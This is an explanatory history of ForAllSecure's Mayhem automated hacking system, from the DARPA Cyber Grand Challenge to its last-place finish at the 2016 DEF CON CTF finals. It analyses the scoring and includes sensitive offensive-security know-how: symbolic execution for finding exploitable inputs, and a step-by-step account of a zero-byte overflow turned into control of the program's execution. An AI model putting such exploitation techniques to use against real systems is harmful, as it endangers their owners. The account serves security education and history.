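# Mayhem at the 2016 DEF CON Capture the Flag finals

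## The Cyber Grand Challenge and how Mayhem worked

In August 2016 a computer system called Mayhem became the first machine to play in the Capture the Flag finals at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. It played against fourteen human teams for three days and finished last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the next team, although it was ahead of some human teams for part of the contest. ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company, built Mayhem, which qualified the day before the finals by beating six other machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest for fully automatic hacking systems run by the US military research agency DARPA.

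### Capture the Flag

In a Capture the Flag contest, or CTF, teams score by breaking into software that the organisers have made flawed on purpose. In many of these contests, called jeopardy-style, the organisers set separate puzzles, sorted by theme, with more points for the harder ones, and the teams never touch each other's machines. The DEF CON finals use the attack-defence format, which is described in *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). Every team looks after a networked computer, and all the computers run the same programs, so a flaw that a team finds in its own copy is also in everyone else's. The team can repair its copy while using the flaw to break into the others. Each break-in yields a secret piece of data, the "flag", which the team hands to the organisers as proof. A slow team therefore fails to score while other teams score against it.

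DEF CON's contest is the longest-running annual event of its kind, and teams must qualify for the finals. The standard of play is very high. David Brumley, who heads ForAllSecure and is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a hacker known as Loki in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Loki, who played for one of the fourteen human teams that Mayhem faced, had won $145,000 at the 2016 Pwn2Own competition by demonstrating previously unknown flaws in Chrome, Edge and Safari.

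### A contest for machines

DARPA announced the CGC in October 2013. Mike Walker, the programme manager, said at the time that defenders needed days to patch a newly discovered flaw, and he hoped automation would cut this to seconds. The rules, among the contest papers in DARPA (2014), called for a "cyber reasoning system", a machine that finds flaws in unfamiliar software, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. Tools already existed for parts of this work, but a human analyst had to run them and combine the results.

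Davidson, a member of a rival team, counts 104 teams that signed up, 28 that took part in the qualifying event and seven that reached the final in the slide deck *A League of Extraordinary Machines*. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, teams in the qualifier on 3 June 2015 received 131 challenge binaries, which were flawed programs in compiled form without their source code. The qualifier was easier than the final because each system worked alone and crashing a program counted as exploiting it. One of the teams that crashed the most programs still did not reach the final, because its patches hurt the programs' performance too much.

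The seven finalists came from universities, small companies and one large defence contractor, Raytheon. The University of Idaho's team had two people. DARPA gave each team the same hardware, 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. During the final these machines were air-gapped, with no wired or wireless connection to the outside world. A robotic arm carried discs of game data out to the organisers, and DARPA had the electricians leave all the cabling in plain view so that nobody could suspect hidden help. First prize was $2 million, second $1 million and third $750,000.

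Sources differ slightly on the number of rounds in the game. Lunge Technology's archive of the final, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, lists 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, while Brumley writes "over 95 rounds" and the ForAllSecure team's podcast gives 95.

### DECREE

To read input, send output or obtain memory, a program makes a request to the operating system, known as a system call. Linux has more than 300 kinds. For the CGC, DARPA built DECREE, a simplified system on top of Linux with seven system calls. They let a program end itself, send data, receive data, wait until a connection was ready, obtain memory, give memory back and get random numbers.

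The small number of system calls mattered because many analysis tools simulate a program rather than simply run it, and an accurate simulation needs a model of what each call does to the program's memory and data. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built the system that came third, describe writing such models for a modern operating system as tedious engineering. With seven calls, a small team could write all the models and spend its time searching for flaws.

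DECREE was also predictable. *What is DECREE?* (2016), a guide by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that organised the DEF CON finals, says that a program given the same starting conditions and input would execute the same instructions every time. Programs could not open files, and they also lacked threads and shared memory, according to *cb-multios*, a later project to move the challenge binaries to ordinary operating systems. An input that crashed a program once would crash it again, which is far from certain with everyday software.

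All this made the contest feasible but limited what it could prove. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the CGC with DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. The 2016 hacking machines would have struggled with real-world software, just as those cars would have struggled in a city.

### How Mayhem found flaws

Mayhem began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, presented the first version, which worked on compiled programs and reported a bug only together with a working exploit for it. In a later trial described by Brumley, Mayhem used about five minutes of computing time on each of the 37,391 programs in Debian Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs, and 250 of its exploits gave an attacker a command prompt. ForAllSecure then spent two years turning the research tool into a system that could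 compete.

Mayhem first translated each new program into an intermediate language that analysis tools can work on. Compiled code is a long list of processor instructions, and the compiler has removed the variable names and data types that would help a reader. To translate, or "lift", these instructions, Mayhem used the Binary Analysis Platform, a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon.

Next came symbolic execution, in which the analyser treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down a given path. Take this small program:

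```
read x                      (an eight-byte whole number)
if 3*x + 7 == 3000001:
    read a message of any length
    copy it into a 64-byte space
else:
    print "no"
```

The flaw is in the fourth line. A message longer than 64 bytes spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to overwrite something important. But only one of about 18 billion billion possible values of x reaches that line. A tool that tried a million random values a second would take about 585,000 years on average to find it.

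A symbolic executor treats x as a symbol instead of guessing its value. When it reaches the `if`, it records the condition for each branch. To enter the first branch, 3x + 7 must equal 3,000,001. The executor passes this equation to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, and gets back x = 999,998. The executor can then treat the length of the message as a second unknown, n, and look for a value that causes trouble, which is any n above 64.

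The method's weakness is the number of paths, which can double at each branch, so thirty branches in a row can produce over a billion. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) explains the two usual ways of coping. An executor can follow one path at a time, but then it wastes effort re-running the same early stretch of the program. Or it can split at every branch and follow all the paths together, but this fills up the memory. Mayhem combined the two approaches and also ranked the paths. It preferred those on which the programmer had already made a mistake, even a harmless one, because an exploitable mistake was more likely to follow.

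Mayhem's partner component, Murphy, was a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Murphy could not solve equations, but it was fast and tracked which inputs reached new parts of the code. A fuzzer of this kind would get stuck at the `if` in the example, but given one input that starts with 999,998, it would soon try a longer message and crash the program.

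Mayhem and Murphy each saved inputs that reached new code to a shared database, and each used the other's finds as starting points. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) quotes the team's blog, which said that the fuzzer found shallow bugs quickly but failed on complex cases, while the symbolic executor got deep into a program but was too slow to explore everything there.

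Brumley reports that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but warns against concluding that fuzzing, the cruder method, was twice as good. The percentages credit only the tool that made the final discovery. Often the fuzzer found a bug after the symbolic executor had first reached a promising part of the code, which the fuzzer would not have reached alone. Another entrant, Trail of Bits, saw the same pattern. Its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that most of the team's crashes started from recorded network traffic, then passed through a fuzzer, a symbolic executor and a fuzzer again.

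Mayhem, which press reports in 2016 called an artificial intelligence, was a program-analysis system that looked only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to look for. It did not use a language model. Language models entered DARPA's contests with the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which *SoK* (2026), a study of that competition, calls a "spiritual successor" to the CGC.

### From a crash to an exploit, and from an exploit to a patch

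In the CGC final, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, as a crash alone was no longer enough. Davidson's slides list two accepted forms. One was to crash the program while controlling at least 20 bits of the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and at least 20 bits of another register. The other was to leak four bytes from a protected page of memory. Symbolic execution helps here too, because its formulas can link the input to the contents of the registers as well as to the program's path. The analyser adds the condition that the instruction pointer holds a chosen value, then solves for an input that satisfies it.

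Mayhem defended programs by rewriting their compiled code directly. Hardening added general protections whether or not Mayhem knew of a flaw. For example, a stack canary is a marker value next to sensitive data, and the program stops if the marker has changed, before an attacker can exploit the change. Control-flow integrity restricts the places to which a program may jump. Once Mayhem had found a particular bug, it used a targeted patch to add a safety check at that spot. From the moment a program arrived, Mayhem also generated test inputs for it and recorded how the original behaved. It replayed these tests on every patched version to see whether anything had broken or slowed down.

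Mayhem could thus choose among several versions of each program, including the flawed original. Keeping the original was a serious option because a team lost points for a patch that slowed the program by more than about 5%, and the program was out of action for a round while the patch went in. According to Brumley, a patch with 5% overhead might not be worth using unless somebody seemed to be attacking. Alex Rebert, the team's captain, said in an interview for ForAllSecure's podcast (Vamosi, *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*) that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, the team assumed rival machines would find it too and considered the patch worthwhile. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input to its opponents anyway, as a bluff to make them waste a round on patching.

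### The final of 4 August 2016

The game started at nine in the morning, in front of 5,000 empty seats, and had reached round 29 by noon. Mayhem did well from the beginning. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Scores as of this round* and its page for the following round show that Mayhem was the first system to prove a flaw in one of the challenge binaries, in round 3, and had replaced that program with a patched version by round 4. Mayhem's lead grew to around 10,000 points.

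Then Mayhem stopped sending anything. The team could see some of the game's network traffic but could not touch their machine, and they noticed that it had been silent for two rounds in a row. They knew this was not a tactic, because they had programmed it to send something every round, if only to confuse the others. They asked DARPA for a reboot. The organisers paused the game, found no fault in the hardware or in their own systems, and refused. Walker said that full autonomy "sometimes means autonomous systems fail". According to Defense One, the outage lasted for about half of the rounds. The public, admitted for the last hours, was watching a condensed replay of the day, so Rebert had to give cheerful interviews on stage about a lead that the team believed it had already lost.

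The team never established the cause. It had kept few logs because the event would happen only once. Contest officials told the members that Mayhem was submitting work for rounds that were already over, which suggests a growing backlog of data. One theory is that a disk in the main database server was failing. Another team member says that they had never done a run that long. This is plausible, since Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that DARPA's practice sessions averaged 30 minutes, enough for about five rounds. A fault that took dozens of rounds to appear would not have shown up in them.

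Mayhem won anyway. Rebert gives two reasons, the large early lead and what he calls an artefact of the scoring system. A silent Mayhem fielded no new patches, so it lost nothing to downtime or slow code, and it suffered little for leaving flaws open because few exploits were in circulation. Figures from the organisers' side bear this out. Chris Eagle (2017), of the contest team, wrote on a security mailing list that the machines had proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the final's 82 sets of challenge binaries, and that most of these were stack overflows, a simple and well-known type. Davidson's slides rank the seven systems on each part of the score:

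| System | Final place | Defence | Offence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Mayhem ranked sixth of seven in both attack and defense, and first in keeping its programs available and fast. The low ranks cover the whole day, including the long stretch in which it did nothing, so they understate how well it attacked and defended while it was running. Still, they show that its victory owed a good deal to the scoring rules, and it went on to face the human teams with a fault that nobody had explained.

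DARPA confirmed the result on the morning of 5 August, and the DEF CON organisers formally invited Mayhem to their finals, which began the same day. The organisers had announced a year earlier that the winning computer would play. Walker, who had once qualified for the finals on a human team, thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes and expected little after that. "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," he said in DARPA (2016), the agency's announcement of the result.

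## How the human contest was changed so that a machine could play

The DEF CON organisers normally gave each team a privileged account on a server. The flawed programs could run on any of several kinds of processor, and players used their exploits against one another over the network. ForAllSecure had built its competition system only to handle DECREE programs and exchange files with DARPA's game server. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) therefore announced in June that the finals would use the CGC's game format. Every program would be a DECREE binary, and humans and machine would share one programming interface, a fixed set of commands for fetching programs and uploading patches and exploits. The human players also got a more readable version with the same functions.

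### The fourteen human teams

According to *Quals Wrapup* (2016) and other posts that spring by the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, six teams earned their places through the 2015 DEF CON finals or five other contests around the world. The other eight came from a 48-hour online jeopardy-style qualifier in May. CTFtime (2016), a site that ranks CTF teams, lists 276 entrants in the qualifier. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon, solved every puzzle with almost six hours to spare. Two of the top ten already had places, so the tenth-ranked team also got in.

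The organisers' announcement at the close of DEF CON 2015 gave teams a year to prepare for DECREE, which was unusual. In *ctf is dead long live ctf*, the player fuzyll recalls that one earlier final switched to a new version of the internet protocol and the team had to rewrite all its defences on the first day. For 2016 the organisers gave plenty of hints. They had put two DECREE puzzles in the 2015 qualifier, and they filled the 2016 one with references to the CGC. In June they joked that everyone must by now have built a "baby's first CRS" (a beginner's cyber reasoning system).

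Some of Mayhem's human opponents had done roughly that. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Eyre, a PPP player, tells Vamosi that PPP wrote tools to automate parts of the analysis and had a small fuzzing system, similar to Mayhem's but less extensive. In *Rise of the Machines*, 宋 (2016) lists the tools that the Chinese team b1o0p built. One compared patched programs with the originals, another helped to write patches, and others searched recorded traffic, replayed it and looked for proofs of vulnerability in it. Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, ran its whole CGC machine, Mechanical Phish, alongside its human players.

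### One attack and one patch, round by round

The organisers explained the new game with invented teams. In round 16, ShadyTel has an exploit for the copy of a program that Milliways is running. ShadyTel cannot launch the exploit directly, so it uploads it as a proof of vulnerability and asks for ten attempts per round because the exploit is unreliable. From round 17, the organisers' system runs the exploit against Milliways ten times a round, mixed in with the pollers.

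A proof of vulnerability is a small program that negotiates with the game system. For the type that controls registers, 宋 writes, the proof first declares which bits it can set, and the game system replies with the values they must take. The attack counts only if the target crashes with exactly those values. A random crash would match both about once in a trillion tries. For the type that leaks memory, the system fills the protected page with fresh random data and specifies where the leaked bytes must come from. That page replaced the flag used in an ordinary CTF.

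Milliways receives a copy of the traffic that reaches its program, notices the repeated attack and confirms that the attack works. In round 20 Milliways uploads a replacement binary. The program then counts as offline throughout round 21, so it fails every poller, and every attack on it fails too. The patched version starts running in round 22.

During round 21 all the other teams can download Milliways's patch. ShadyTel takes a copy, presumably to look for a way round it. A third team, the Psychoholics, also takes one. They have already fixed the same flaw, but they see that Milliways has also made the program smaller and faster, so they run Milliways's version as their own.

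This sharing is the consensus evaluation rule. The organisers defended it by arguing that commercial patches do not stay secret either, since attackers study them to learn what they fix. Tyler, PPP's captain, told Vamosi that it also ruled out easy tricks, such as shifting every address in a program by six so that existing exploits fail. But *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the designers of the CGC's scoring, reports that several CGC teams hid back doors in their patches, so that anyone who copied one would be open to attack. No machine in the CGC was caught this way.

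Pollers check that a patched program still works, which is necessary because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. In the CGC, the author of each program also wrote a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each of which checked the program's answer. 宋 gives the example of a program that stores airports and routes. Its generator repeatedly chooses at random between adding an airport, deleting one, printing the list and looking for a route. A team would lose points if its patch broke any of these functions.

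Teams could also program a firewall in front of their software. A rule might cut off any connection containing a sequence of bytes from a known attack. Teams uploaded these rules as they did patches, and their rivals could read them. A rule that was too broad would also block the pollers. In the CGC, filtering also slowed a team's programs by an amount the team could not measure in advance. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that five of the seven machines did not program the firewall. The firewall was more useful as the source of the traffic recordings. Rebert says that players get many of their exploits by studying what other teams send.

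### The scoring formula

In the CGC, each team received a score for every program in every round, and its total was the sum of them all:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Price and colleagues define the three terms. Availability runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two scores, one for the share of pollers the program passes and one for its speed and use of memory and disk space. Security is 2 if no opponent exploited the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation is 1 plus the fraction of opponents the team exploited, so it runs from 1 to 2. Because the score is the product of the three terms, a team cannot make up for a broken program by attacking well.

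It is not certain that the DEF CON finals used exactly these numbers. The organisers promised the "same game format" and republished DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide built on the same three terms, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call the two contests' structure identical. None of them gives the constants for the DEF CON game. If the constants were the same, the main difference was that each team had 14 opponents instead of six. One program in one round would then have been worth the following:

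| Situation | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle team, nobody exploits it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Idle team, somebody exploits it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Team exploits 7 of 14 opponents, nobody exploits it | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Team exploits 7 of 14 opponents, somebody exploits it | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Team is replacing the program | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 |

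An idle team always earns something and can outscore an active one. A team that does nothing and escapes attack gets 200 points, while a team that exploits half of the other teams but has a vulnerability in its own copy gets 150.

By two calculations, a machine that never acted would have finished third in the CGC. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to give such a machine 258,500 points, assuming that it lost its security bonus only in rounds when an exploit succeeded against somebody. Team Shellphish made the harsher assumption that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle machine would suffer the same attack in every later round. It still came third, with 255,678 points. Both figures may be a little high, because some exploits that failed against patched opponents might have worked on a machine that never patched.

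The formula also shows when a patch is worthwhile. If an opponent is exploiting a program every round and the team has no exploit of its own, leaving the program alone earns 100 points a round. Replacing it earns nothing for one round and 200 in each round after that, so the team is level after two rounds and ahead from the third. If nobody can exploit the program, a patch loses 200 points. Exploits were few in the CGC, so patching only rarely was a good policy there. It was probably a worse one against fourteen expert human teams, because they would attack more of the programs.

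These rules also keep the scores close together. PPP won the DEF CON finals with 113,555 points, only about 1.6 times Mayhem's total. Mayhem finished 1,321 points behind the team above it. With the CGC's scoring constants, a team loses that many points when an opponent exploits one of its programs for about thirteen rounds.

### A second game server

Mayhem had never played on the system that ran the DEF CON finals. DARPA had kept its own game servers secret, even from the CGC finalists, in case somebody found a way to attack the contest itself. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that the finalists instead got a partial imitation, which could start a game but could not run exploits, test patches or compute scores. The DEF CON organisers pointed the human teams to the same imitation. According to Tyler, DARPA was just as careful with the organisers, and had them write a completely different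 system that was supposed to accept the same commands, so that a weakness in one would not reveal a weakness in the other.

Two programs written to the same specification often differ in small ways, which people normally find by testing. DARPA's *Event FAQ* confirms that the CGC finalists could rehearse on DARPA's real servers. Those rehearsals revealed at least one error in the servers, which set an upper limit on the reported performance figures instead of a lower limit. DARPA corrected it in the spring of 2016. The DEF CON organisers, however, learned which machine would play only on the day their contest began, and Tyler says that they never really got to test their system with Mayhem.

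The organisers missed at least two mistakes. The recordings of network traffic had sender and receiver swapped, which people could easily allow for but Mayhem could not. The system also failed to run proofs of vulnerability again in later rounds, contrary to what the organisers had told some teams. To correct this second mistake, they re-ran the game after the conference, and published Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) in September. Human players do not seem to have minded much. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016) quotes one who called the infrastructure "amazingly solid".

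The organisers allowed people to help Mayhem, which the CGC had not. Tyler says that they "loosen the rules a bit" and let some humans work on the Mayhem team. Rebert describes some of the team as just sitting there to make sure that Mayhem ran smoothly, but he also spent much of one night changing its software to cope with the traffic recordings. Neither says exactly what help was allowed, for example whether a team member could have studied a program and passed on a hint. The organisers called Mayhem the first autonomous computer system to play in their contest. That fairly describes how it found and patched flaws, but it had human help during the contest.

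It is also unclear how much computing power Mayhem had against the human teams. It had DARPA's 64 servers for the CGC, but neither the organisers in their posts nor the team in its recollections said whether it kept them for the next three days or moved to a smaller system.

### Which changes helped the machine

The move to DECREE helped Mayhem most, because Mayhem could not have taken part without it. Taking away the teams' control of their servers probably helped too. In earlier finals, defenders had used that control for what the organisers call "superman defenses", such as running a program inside a virtual machine that kept the flag out of reach. Mayhem had no way to deal with such improvised protections. Consensus evaluation also created a lot of dull work that suits a computer. Eyre recalls having to analyse several versions of the patches from each of about fifteen teams, and to keep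 track of which exploits would still work against which teams.

But the humans gained from some of the same changes. They had a fixed platform to build tools for, and they could copy a good patch instead of writing one. Tyler and another PPP player also knew the format very well, because they had been on the Mayhem team for the CGC.

The choice of programs clearly favoured the humans. Tyler remembers the CGC as having about 100 programs of easy to medium difficulty, with perhaps a few slightly harder ones, and the DEF CON finals as having "maybe a dozen binaries or less", all of them very hard. 宋 counts 82 sets of programs at the CGC and eight at DEF CON, so Tyler's numbers are about right. The difficulty is Tyler's own judgement, but Tyler worked on both contests. Price and colleagues agree that the CGC's programs were simple and much smaller than most real network software.

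A machine does best when there are many programs to search at once, more than a team of people could read. The CGC had about fifteen in play in most rounds and kept replacing them. DEF CON had only eight over three days, so a human team could put several people on each one for hours. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem had exploited 11 challenge sets in the CGC, ten of them before its breakdown. At that rate, it would probably have exploited one or two of the programs at DEF CON, even if they had been no harder than the CGC's.

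## What Mayhem did in three days of play

Play ran from 11 a.m. on Friday 5 August 2016 to 2 p.m. on Sunday, according to CTFtime. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, promised to release a complete database of the game, and their event page links to a torrent of data from the finals. But neither their posts nor the players' recollections give Mayhem's score round by round, so this account relies mostly on what people said afterwards.

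Most of those people had a stake in it. Rebert co-founded ForAllSecure, and Brumley heads the company and was faculty mentor to PPP, the winning human team. Tyler and another PPP player, Ned, helped build Mayhem. Erye Hernandez (mostly "Eyre" in the podcast's transcript) played for PPP but did not work on Mayhem. ForAllSecure also produced the podcast on which four of the five speak. Only the organisers and 宋, who played for second-placed b1o0p, had no tie to Mayhem or PPP. The builders were not especially boastful, though, and Tyler told Vamosi that Mayhem "didn't do very well at all".

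### Ahead of some teams

Nobody describes the opening minutes, when Walker thought automation might have an edge. ForAllSecure published timings for only one program. Mayhem took 22 minutes to find a first crash in it and an hour and three quarters to produce an exploit, so on that program, at least, it was too slow to gain an edge in the opening minutes.

There is better evidence that Mayhem was competitive for long stretches. Brumley writes that it was beating some of the teams on two of the three days, but doesn't say which two. Rebert remembers it as second or third from last "during the meat of the competition", which would put it ahead of one or two teams. The organisers agree that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams "many times throughout the game".

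The scoring rules may explain part of this. Before anyone has an exploit, all the teams earn about the same, and a team that uploads a patch loses a round's points on that program. A human team that patched early could therefore fall behind Mayhem, then overtake it once the players had finished their exploits. It is impossible to tell how often that happened without the scores for each round.

### The swapped traffic

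The traffic recordings were useful for copying exploits, and Tyler says players also rely on them for a first idea of what harder programs do.

The recordings had sender and receiver swapped, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared as an attack by Mayhem on PPP. PPP's players noticed the swap and read the recordings in reverse. Mayhem's builders had not written code to check the game's own data for errors, and according to Rebert, Mayhem "never really understood that at all". Neither he nor Tyler explains what Mayhem did with the recordings. If it used them as example inputs, it may have been sending programs their own replies.

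According to 宋's slides, the traffic was faulty for the first two days. If so, Rebert spent Saturday night changing the software, and Mayhem had usable recordings only for Sunday's play. It then found a few more crashes, which Rebert calls "pretty significant", apparently because it had found so few before. He does not say whether any crash led to an exploit that scored.

Shellphish's experience suggests how much Mayhem lost. The team gave its own machine, Mechanical Phish, the inputs its players used on each program, and the machine started its searches from them. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on this human input. Some were so deep in the programs that the machine could not have reached them alone. Recorded traffic is less useful than a skilled partner's input, but it was Mayhem's main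 source of information about how others used the programs.

The repair also limits how far Mayhem can be called autonomous here. In the CGC final, DARPA would not even reboot Mayhem. In the CGC's qualifying round, people could start, restart and monitor their systems but could not use any knowledge of the programs being tested. Rebert went further by changing Mayhem's code during play. By his account, he corrected how Mayhem read the game's data and gave it no information about any flaw, so Mayhem still found its bugs by itself. But it could not have run properly through the contest without his help. Rebert concluded that there is value in "having people in the loop".

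### The zero-byte exploit

Mayhem's best-documented success came against LEGIT_00004, a program that kept a small file system in memory and took typed commands such as "copy". Security Boulevard's *Case Study* (2016), a reprint of ForAllSecure's own blog post, reports that Mayhem found a mistake the program's author had made by accident. The author had deliberately planted a different flaw, a tricky memory leak, and did not expect Mayhem to find it.

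The copy command set aside 20 bytes for a file's name. If a name was longer, the program stopped storing characters after the twentieth but kept counting them. It then wrote a zero byte, which usually marks the end of text, at the position it had counted to. By choosing the length of the name, an attacker could put one zero byte somewhere beyond the 20 bytes, but could not write any other value there.

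The main part of the program used an address saved nearby in memory as a reference point for finding its variables. Mayhem's input put the zero on the last byte of this address, which moved the reference point down by 244 bytes. When the copy command finished, the program carried on as normal but looked for its variables in the wrong places.

This made a second stage possible. The space for the next typed command now overlapped the memory where the program had stored the address to continue from after reading that command. A long enough command overwrote the address, and the program jumped to wherever the attacker chose.

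DECREE made this easier than an ordinary computer would have. 宋's slides list two standard protections that DECREE lacked. One shuffles the addresses of a program's data, and the other stops the processor from running data as code. Ned explains in the podcast that when addresses are shuffled, attackers commonly need a second flaw that leaks an address before they can use the first. On DECREE, Mayhem could rely on the addresses being the same every time.

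The organisers released the program in round 65. Mayhem found its first crash after 22 minutes and, just under 25 minutes in, a promising one at the point where a function returns. It took another 80 minutes to find a crash that it could turn into a full exploit. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe a similar limit in Mechanical Phish, which could not go back and arrange a program's memory before triggering a bug. It depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with the memory already arranged as needed.

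In describing a bug that defeated PPP, Brumley says Mayhem reasoned through a very complicated program state "in a fraction of a second". If he means this exploit, he can only be describing a single step, because the whole job took an hour and 45 minutes. That is still quick for a bug that, according to the blog post, other teams had noticed but thought too hard to use.

### One exploit or several?

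Tyler, Hernandez and Brumley each tell a story in which Mayhem exploits a bug that PPP was stuck on. Tyler's is certainly about the zero byte, because his description of the exploit, with its altered address and scrambled variables, matches the blog post step by step. PPP knew it could crash the program by writing a zero byte out of bounds, but thought it would be "really annoying" to turn that crash into control of the registers.

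Hernandez remembers that George Hotz, a PPP player famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, had found a bug and was slowly writing an exploit for it when Mayhem attacked PPP through the same bug. Brumley says only that PPP was looking at a line of code that seemed vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it.

These are probably three memories of one event. All three involve a bug that PPP had already seen, and Hernandez quotes Hotz using the same word, "annoying". But some details fit badly. Tyler learned of the exploit only afterwards, while Hernandez says that "we" saw it arrive during play, and in her version PPP had not given up. Tyler may have missed it at the time, or may mean that the explanation came later. Hernandez also introduces her story as "also very memorable", which might mean she is describing a second bug, although the podcast's editing could have created that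 impression. Only Tyler's version can be tied to LEGIT_00004 with confidence, so the three accounts should not count as three successes.

The total number of programs Mayhem exploited is also unclear. 宋 mentions a claim that it solved seven of the eight, but thinks this is probably untrue because one program often contained several flaws. As Ned understands it, Mayhem "solved some problems" but had trouble with the exploits.

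### The patches that people copied

Consensus evaluation also let human players judge Mayhem's patches. Tyler says that PPP often looked at one, decided that Mayhem had done a good job, and used it. Tyler was not worried about a hidden back door, having worked on Mayhem and knowing that it would not add one. ForAllSecure had considered using back doors in the CGC but left them out for fear that they would go wrong.

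PPP saw in the traffic that other teams were running Mayhem's patches too. Those teams did not have Tyler's inside knowledge, and the patches were hard to inspect because Mayhem's programs had all been through a tool that rebuilds compiled code. 宋 admits to being unable to understand the result. Tyler suggests that some teams copied a patch because another team had already chosen it, which is a weaker endorsement than an expert's inspection. PPP's own use of the patches is better evidence of their quality, because PPP was the strongest team in the contest and had the tools and people to write its own.

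Mayhem earned nothing when rivals copied its patches. The copying may have hurt it, because a rival running its patch was safe from any exploit Mayhem had for the same flaw.

### The final scores

Legitimate Business Syndicate published the following totals. It writes the name of the fourteenth team as 侍, which CTFtime gives as Samurai.

| Place | Team | Score | Behind the team above | Share of winner's score |
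|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | – | 100% |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 14,664 | 87% |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 1,423 | 86% |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 3,929 | 82% |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 2,208 | 80% |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 6,919 | 74% |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 3,553 | 71% |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 47 | 71% |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 2,294 | 69% |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 474 | 69% |
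| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 322 | 68% |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 2,402 | 66% |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 1,327 | 65% |
| 14 | Samurai | 73,368 | 625 | 65% |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | 1,321 | 63% |

Mayhem was 41,508 points behind PPP and had about 89% of the median human score.

On the podcast, Vamosi says that PPP scored 133,000 points and Mayhem 73,000, and that the team just above Mayhem was only 300 points ahead. His figure for PPP is nearly 20,000 too high, perhaps because one digit is wrong, and the real gap above Mayhem was more than four times as large. Hernandez refers to "16 other humans", but there were fourteen human teams.

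The traffic fault may have kept Mayhem from finishing fourteenth. If the CGC's scoring constants applied, one extra exploit that worked against half of the opponents would have earned at least 50 points a round, or 100 if nobody was exploiting Mayhem's own copy of the program. At those rates, Mayhem would have closed the gap to fourteenth place in 14 to 27 rounds, so a single exploit copied from an opponent's traffic on the first day might have been enough. The fault is a much less convincing explanation for the gap between Mayhem and PPP.

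These scores come from the organisers' re-run of the game. In the live contest, a team that relied on the organisers to keep running its exploits lost attack points, and its victims kept defence points they should have lost.

Their announcement gives no earlier ranking, so it does not show whether the correction changed Mayhem's standing. The correction may well have lowered it. If Mayhem sent something every round, as its builders had intended in the CGC, its exploits would have kept running while those of some human teams stopped. The live scoreboard would then have overstated Mayhem's standing, and Rebert's memory of second or third from last might be too high as well.

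### What an idle team would have earned

An idle team earns between 100 and 200 points per program per round under the CGC's constants. Dividing Team Shellphish's estimate of an idle machine's CGC score by the 1,422 program-rounds in fuzyll's breakdown of the CGC data gives an average of about 180 points. The average would surely have been lower against human experts.

How many program-rounds DEF CON had is not clear from the published accounts, but PPP's score gives a way to estimate it. If PPP averaged 200 points, for example, there were about 568. The table shows what an idle team would have earned on several such assumptions:

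| PPP's average per program-round | Idle team, always exploited | Idle team, exploited half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75,700 | 113,600 |
| 200 | 56,800 | 85,200 |
| 250 | 45,400 | 68,100 |
| 300 | 37,900 | 56,800 |

An average of 300 is very unlikely, because PPP would have needed, for instance, to exploit half of its opponents on every program in every round without ever being exploited or going offline itself. An idle team would therefore probably have earned more than half of Mayhem's 72,047 points, and might have beaten Mayhem.

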